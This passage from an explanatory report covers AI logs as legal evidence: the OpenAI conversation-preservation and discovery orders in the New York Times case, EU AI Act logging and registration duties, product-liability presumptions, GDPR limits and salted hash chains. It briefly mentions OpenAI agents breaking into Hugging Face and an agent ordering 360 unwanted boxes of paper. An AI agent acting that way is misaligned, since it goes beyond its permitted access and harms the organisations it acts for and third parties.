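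In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep every conversation, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the ones that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do this without an order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output log data that it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

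OpenAI replied that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the relatively few that had been deleted could add little. Three days later, Wang answered that OpenAI was assuming the deleted conversations were like the rest. She had earlier imagined someone who used ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete everything.

A large archive does not solve this problem. Suppose 100 of a million conversations repeat a news article, a rate of 0.01%. If users delete 10% of their ordinary conversations but 60% of those 100, the archive retains 899,910 ordinary conversations and 40 that repeat an article. The rate in the archive is then about 0.0044%, less than half the true rate. Taking a larger sample from the same archive would reduce the sampling error but would not correct this bias.

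Nobody had shown that users deleted conversations because they were infringing copyright. When District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June, he called it a "permissible inference" that some would do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Judge Wang had invited the parties to suggest ways of testing whether the deleted conversations differed from the others, which would be impossible if the deleted conversations were not preserved.

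The main objection to the order was privacy. OpenAI argued in a court filing of 3 June, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), that the order overrode the choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence that this was necessary. Judge Wang had told a hearing in May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). But a user who deletes a conversation may not want anyone to keep it, even if few people can read it.

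The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to save newly deleted conversations as of 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. OpenAI had to keep the conversations it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving deleted conversations from accounts linked to about 90 websites that the news organisations had named, wherever the users were. This narrower duty affects far fewer people and focuses on accounts that the plaintiffs had some reason to examine.

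### Handing over 20 million conversations

In late 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations after removing details that identified users. OpenAI objected that this would be one of the largest transfers of private information that a federal court had ever ordered. According to OpenAI (2025), the plaintiffs had conceded that at most 0.006% of the conversations, or 1,200, might support their claim about word-for-word copying. Judge Wang disputed that the plaintiffs had conceded this.

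OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. This would have protected many more users, but the plaintiffs could not have checked what the search had missed. When OpenAI used a search to choose transcripts for METR, its first set missed most of the agents' activity.

Judge Wang rejected the offer, and Judge Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He found that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). The court relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order restricting how the parties may use the material.

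*Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* dismisses both protections, arguing that people can trace much supposedly anonymous data back to individuals. Conversations are especially difficult to anonymise because someone who describes a rare illness, a small employer and a recent divorce may still be recognisable after software deletes their name and address. The protective order reduces this danger by limiting what the lawyers and experts can do with the data, but it would do little after a leak.

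In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs on top of the 20 million conversations, all 88 million from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A sample taken after the filter would probably understate how often the earlier system copied articles.

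### When one side keeps the records

In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted logs and concealed for two years that it could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their articles. They relied on the April deposition of Vinnie Monaco, an OpenAI employee. Crane-Newman, who writes for one of the newspapers suing OpenAI, reported in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* that the public version of the filing blacked out Monaco's admissions, so outsiders cannot check the claim. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

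In its formal response in August, OpenAI denied that it had violated the preservation order or misrepresented its ability to search. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the company also opposed a penalty that could stop it from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI had fought against handing over this sample but now wanted to use it in its defence.

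Tesla also found the missing file useful once the plaintiffs had recovered it, so a company's failure to produce a log is weak evidence that the log would have hurt its case. But the company usually knows or can find out what the log contains before the other side does. It can look harder for records that help it, and its opponent may never learn which records it did not look for.

Courts have limited means of correcting this. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to keep them from its opponent. Carelessness can leave the same gap in the records as dishonesty, and the evidence of intent is often in the company's own files. If the judge finds carelessness but no intent, the remedy must be milder, such as ordering the company to pay the other side's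 costs.

The Tesla plaintiffs overcame the gap because the police had kept the car's computers for five years, where the manufacturer could not access them. Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he could not extract the file from a similar accident today. Tighter access controls make it harder for a thief or a dishonest owner to tamper with a record, but they also leave only the manufacturer able to read it.

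A car could reduce this dependence by sending the police a hash of the snapshot when it uploads the file. The hash would prove that the file existed and expose any later change, but recovering a deleted file would require a second copy outside the company. The police have good reason to hold such a copy after a fatal crash, but a second copy of ChatGPT's logs would give another organisation the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, most of whom have nothing to do with any lawsuit.

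## The European Union's logging duties and the data-protection limits on them

In both American cases, the parties fought over records that a company had kept for its own reasons. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to create records of how AI systems run if the Act classes those systems as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, scoring people's credit and recognising faces at a distance. AI is also high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, and that product needs an outside assessment before sale.

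Most of the agents described so far fall outside both lists. For example, the Act doesn't require anyone to log an agent that buys printer paper. It also largely exempts research and testing that take place before a system reaches the market, so the duty would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### What companies must log

The rule on design, in the European Commission's *Article 12*, is that a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to capture events that help with three tasks:

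- noticing when the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or when someone has substantially modified it
- monitoring by the provider, the company that sells the system under its own name
- monitoring by the deployer, which in the Act means the organisation that uses the system in its work

Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the same duty. Both rules apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, so an employer that uses a hiring tool on the provider's servers may have no logs to keep.

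Suppose such a tool ranks 300 applicants, and nobody over 50 reaches the shortlist. One provider's log might read "10:02, ranked 300 applicants, no errors". Another's might also include the model version, each applicant's score and every change a recruiter made to the list. Only the fuller log would help an investigator tell whether the model, a recent update or a recruiter had excluded the older applicants. The shorter log arguably breaches Article 12 because it does little to reveal a risk to fundamental rights, but Article 12 does not specify which fields would be enough.

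The EU's AI Act sets minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police list. The logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. Keeping only the matched images protects the privacy of passers-by. But if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log has no image to help investigate the miss.

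The Act sets no file format and does not require a hash chain, an outside checkpoint or any other way to reveal changes to a log. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be protected against outsiders who try to alter them. That protection may extend to their logs, but a provider can still edit its own records. The Act also does not require a second writer, although the Hearsay experiment showed that even a sealed log may be incomplete.

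A log of the software's actions can also miss what people did with the results. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for compliance when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. In the hiring example, a recruiter may have approved the shortlist in two seconds without opening it. The software could have worked as designed, and a log of its outputs would contain nothing unusual.

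### The new dates and the unfinished standards

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, citing delays with technical standards and national authorities. It did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26(6).

| System | Example | When the logging duties apply |
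|---|---|---|
| Annex III use | Tool that ranks job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I product | Insulin pump with AI dosing | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Warehouse robot | Under separate rules, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Design already on the market | Hiring tool first sold in early 2027 | Only after a significant change to the design |
| Existing system meant for public authorities | Tool that assesses benefit claims | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

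The exemption for existing designs covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies without the required logs for as long as the design stays the same. Most AI products change often, which should limit the exemption's effect, but there could be disputes over whether a new model version counts as a significant change.

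Two standards are meant to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and in 2025 it became a draft international standard, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging together with transparency and human oversight. In autumn 2026, Zhao reported that standards bodies were still drafting guidance on logging, and found that the documents available at the time did not state which records would settle a particular claim about an agent.

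The European draft matters more in law. Once the EU cites a finished European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. An international standard has no such effect until the European bodies adopt it and the EU cites it. Until the EU cites a standard, each provider has to work out for itself what "appropriate" traceability means and may have to redo the work later. The Commission also has to publish guidelines on applying Articles 12 and 26. By 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin, it has to publish a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale.

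### Registration, withdrawal and recall

The Act has its own identifier for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database before selling them. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires each entry to include the system's trade name, an "unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable, the countries where it is available, and whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled.

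The registration entry identifies a product, so a thousand running copies of one hiring tool share the same entry. The required fields don't include a hash of the model or a public key, so an inspector who finds a program on an employer's server can't confirm cryptographically that it is the registered one. In this respect, the reference is more like the serial-number stickers in the Supermicro case than a key inside a chip.

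Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can see the register's entries for policing, migration and border control, and systems in critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. Medical devices and other Annex I products need no entry, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In August 2026, the website of the Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* still carried the label "POC", apparently for proof of concept.

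Registration restricts access when a public authority finds that a system it has chosen is missing from the database, because the authority may not then use it. This is the only situation in which registration has that effect. Private employers have no equivalent duty to check the database.

Providers and deployers have the first responsibility for shutting a system off. A deployer with reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. In the European Commission's published text, Article 20 requires a provider whose system breaks the rules to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and to investigate the causes of any risk.

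If they fail to act, national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can step in. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure:

1. The authority evaluates a system that it has good reason to consider a risk.
2. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period, normally 15 working days at most.
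3. If the company does too little, the authority itself restricts or bans the system in its country, or has it withdrawn or recalled.
4. It notifies the Commission and the other EU countries, with details that identify the system and its supply chain.
5. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

Withdrawal stops further supply of a system, while recall aims to get it back from its users or put it out of use. A provider can easily switch off a system on its own servers, but recalling copies that customers run themselves depends on each customer complying, as with published models.

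Three weeks may be slow for software that makes decisions every second, and some cases could take longer. The EU's AI Office now has sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority that wants action against one of these systems must ask the AI Office, which should announce within four months whether it intends to act.

*Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities* (ai-act-law.eu) allows an authority investigating a failure to demand the provider's logs. It gives no such right to people harmed by the system, who need another law to obtain the logs.

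### Claiming compensation with and without a log

For physical injuries, the relevant law is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must write into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless.

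Suppose that in 2029 a patient buys an insulin pump that uses AI to set doses from the readings of another company's glucose sensor. One night the pump delivers ten units instead of one, and the patient spends a week in hospital. The sensor may have sent a false reading, the pump's software may have miscalculated, or the patient may have entered a meal by mistake.

The patient must first give the court enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the hospital's blood test results and the dose shown on the pump's display. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

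| What happened to the pump's log | Likely effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer produces it, and it shows a normal reading followed by a tenfold dose | Strong evidence of a defect in the pump's software |
| The manufacturer produces it, and it shows a false high reading | Evidence against the sensor, and against the pump if it should have rejected the reading |
| The manufacturer produces it, and it shows a large meal that the patient entered | A possible defence for the manufacturer |
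| The manufacturer has it but defies the order | The court presumes that the pump is defective |
| The pump could not record one, although the law required it to | The court presumes that the pump is defective |
| The manufacturer lawfully deleted it before the claim | No presumption from the missing log alone |

The presumption that applies when a product lacks a logging function comes from the Directive's rule on products that break mandatory safety requirements. The Directive's recitals give the absence of legally required logging as an example. Article 12 is therefore more useful to injured people than it seems from the AI Act alone, though the Act's logging duty does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

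If the court presumes a defect, the patient still has to show that it caused the injury. The court will presume causation too if the damage is typical of such a defect, and dangerously low blood sugar is a typical result of too much insulin. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Unlike the American penalty for lost electronic records, the presumption for withholding evidence doesn't require proof that the company meant to hide anything.

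Patients have the most difficulty proving a defect when the logs were lawfully deleted. A court can still presume a defect if the product's complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. Here the hospital tests and the display might be enough to show that. They probably would not be enough in a less obvious case, such as a pump that gave slightly too much insulin for months.

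The retention periods make this problem common. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible, and normally loses the right to sue ten years after the product reached the market. A company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted them two and a half years before the three-year deadline. Six months would have covered the slowest discovery among the 2026 agent incidents, but not the search for the Tesla crash file, which took more than five years. Article 19 requires companies to keep logs for a suitable period, which can be longer than six months, so both a manufacturer and a patient whose log has been deleted can argue that a medical device needs longer retention.

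The Directive also provides no compensation for many AI failures. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. An office that pays for 360 unwanted boxes of paper has a business loss, which the Directive does not cover, and an applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejected usually has no qualifying damage either. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

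### Data protection limits what companies may keep

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts logs that contain information about an identifiable person, so a company cannot keep every log forever in case of a lawsuit. Three GDPR rules apply directly to audit trails. Data minimisation allows a company to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise the data once that purpose has ended. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances.

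The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, as the European Union restated in July 2026, and the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where data-protection law provides otherwise. In practice, the two laws conflict less during the first six months than afterwards. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep by law or needs for legal claims, so the pump's manufacturer could normally refuse to delete a four-month-old dosing log. The German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen describes six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules.

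After that, the company needs a different reason to keep the logs. A known accident is a good reason, but the possibility that some patient may sue one day is much weaker, because it would justify keeping everybody's health data for ten years. As a compromise, the company could keep the full log of any night with an alarm, an unusual dose or a complaint, and delete the rest. This fails when nobody notices the harm in time, as with the pump that gave slightly too much insulin for months.

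Minimisation is easier to reconcile with tracing failures, because an investigator needs the events more than the names. The reading, the dose, the time and the software version are enough to work out why the pump delivered ten units. The manufacturer can store the patient's name separately under a random code. The log remains personal data while someone can match the code to the patient, but a thief who steals only the log learns much less.

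### Erasing an entry without breaking the chain

If a company erases one entry from an ordinary hash chain, an auditor can no longer check the chain across the gap. On a public blockchain, the company can't erase anything.

The usual answer is to keep personal data outside the chain and put only a salted hash in it. A salt is a random number that the company hashes together with the entry, like those that hide an agent's attributes in selective disclosure. Write mᵢ for the text of entry i and sᵢ for its salt. The company calculates

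cᵢ = H(sᵢ, mᵢ)

and then builds the chain from these values instead of the text:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

To erase entry 2, the company deletes m₂ and s₂ but keeps c₂. An auditor can still calculate h₂ from h₁ and c₂, and every later fingerprint matches.

The salt stops people from recovering short entries by guessing. Without it, a computer that tests a billion hashes a second could try every nine-digit phone number in about a second. With a 128-bit salt that nobody has kept, the computer would also have to guess the salt. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts, and trying them all with just one phone number would take around 10²² years at the same speed.

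A company can also make entries unreadable by encrypting each one with a separate key and destroying that key when it has to erase the entry. This works only if nobody has a copy of the key or can recalculate it. The blockchain-based recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues derives each entry's key from a key for the whole batch, which it derives from a master secret. In an audit, an operator can therefore open three entries out of a thousand without revealing the others. But an operator who destroys one entry's key can derive it again from the batch key. To erase a single entry for good, the operator has to delete the encrypted text itself, which is possible because the text is stored off the blockchain.

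The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed these methods in guidelines on blockchains that it issued for consultation in April 2025. It generally advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data-protection principles. It also rejects the excuse that deletion is technically impossible, because a company that chose the technology should have planned for erasure.

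| Method | What stays on the blockchain | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data kept elsewhere | A hash or other reference | Preferable, because the company can delete the data itself |
| Salted hash | The hash | Still personal data while the original and the salt exist, but deleting both can make it anonymous |
| Encryption with a key that the company later destroys | The encrypted text | Still personal data, and encryption that is strong today may become weak |

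The Board's caution about encryption is well founded, because a public blockchain preserves the encrypted text and someone could break the cipher in thirty years. Its position on hashes is less strict. A checkpoint covering a whole batch of salted entries is a 32-byte string that reveals nothing about any patient to an outsider. The EU's Court of Justice supported a similar distinction in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025, when it held that coded data may be personal for a company that can identify the people concerned but not for a recipient that cannot.

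A log can therefore combine permanent proof with temporary data, but later investigators lose information. After the company erases entry 2, the chain still proves that an entry existed between entries 1 and 3, but not what it contained. If that entry held the false sensor reading, nobody can use the log to trace the overdose to its cause. In Zhao's terms, a claim that depended on the entry becomes undecidable. A dishonest company could also use a privacy request as a pretext for removing a damaging entry, so companies should have to record the number of each entry they erase, the date and the legal reason.

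A second log writer adds to the difficulty because it creates another copy of the personal data. It could store only salted hashes, which would be enough to check a log that the company produces but not to replace one that the company has lost.

### Whether the duties are too weak or too costly

The main argument that the duties are too weak is that a company can satisfy the wording of Article 12 with a log that only the company writes, that it could alter without leaving a trace, and that it may delete after six months. Such a log can help an honest provider find a fault, but it is poor evidence in a dispute between a provider and a deployer over who caused a failure, because each would be relying on its own records.

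Supporters of loose wording can reply that the same Article has to cover face recognition, credit scoring and lifts, and that no single list of fields would suit them all. Standards are also easier to revise than legislation. These are good reasons to leave the fields to a standard, but they explain less well why the Act does not mention checkpoints, which work the same way for any kind of log.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the gaps that small deployers are likely to miss. The European Union has acknowledged that late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. Its July regulation lets smaller companies use simplified technical documentation and extends a lighter form of quality management to all small and medium-sized firms, but it does not reduce their logging duties. The maximum fine for breaking these duties is usually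 €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms it is whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €4 million would risk at most €120,000.

Storage is a small part of the burden. Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their full system added 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second to each entry. An insulin pump that logs a reading every five minutes makes about 52,700 entries in six months, so the added protection would need roughly 27 megabytes per patient. Most of the burden is deciding which events to record, justifying how long to keep them, answering requests for erasure and proving all this to an inspector. A small provider without a legal department has to do much of this work before the standards are finished.

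More precise rules could reduce costs for small firms and make the logs better evidence. A standard that listed the fields for a hiring tool and required a daily checkpoint with an outside party would save each provider from designing its own log, and the checkpoint would not have to reveal anything about applicants. Requiring a second writer for every high-risk system would be much harder to justify, since a small firm would have to pay for another recorder and protect another set of personal data. The case for a second writer is strongest where a failure can injure someone and the manufacturer would otherwise hold the only record, as with the insulin pump.
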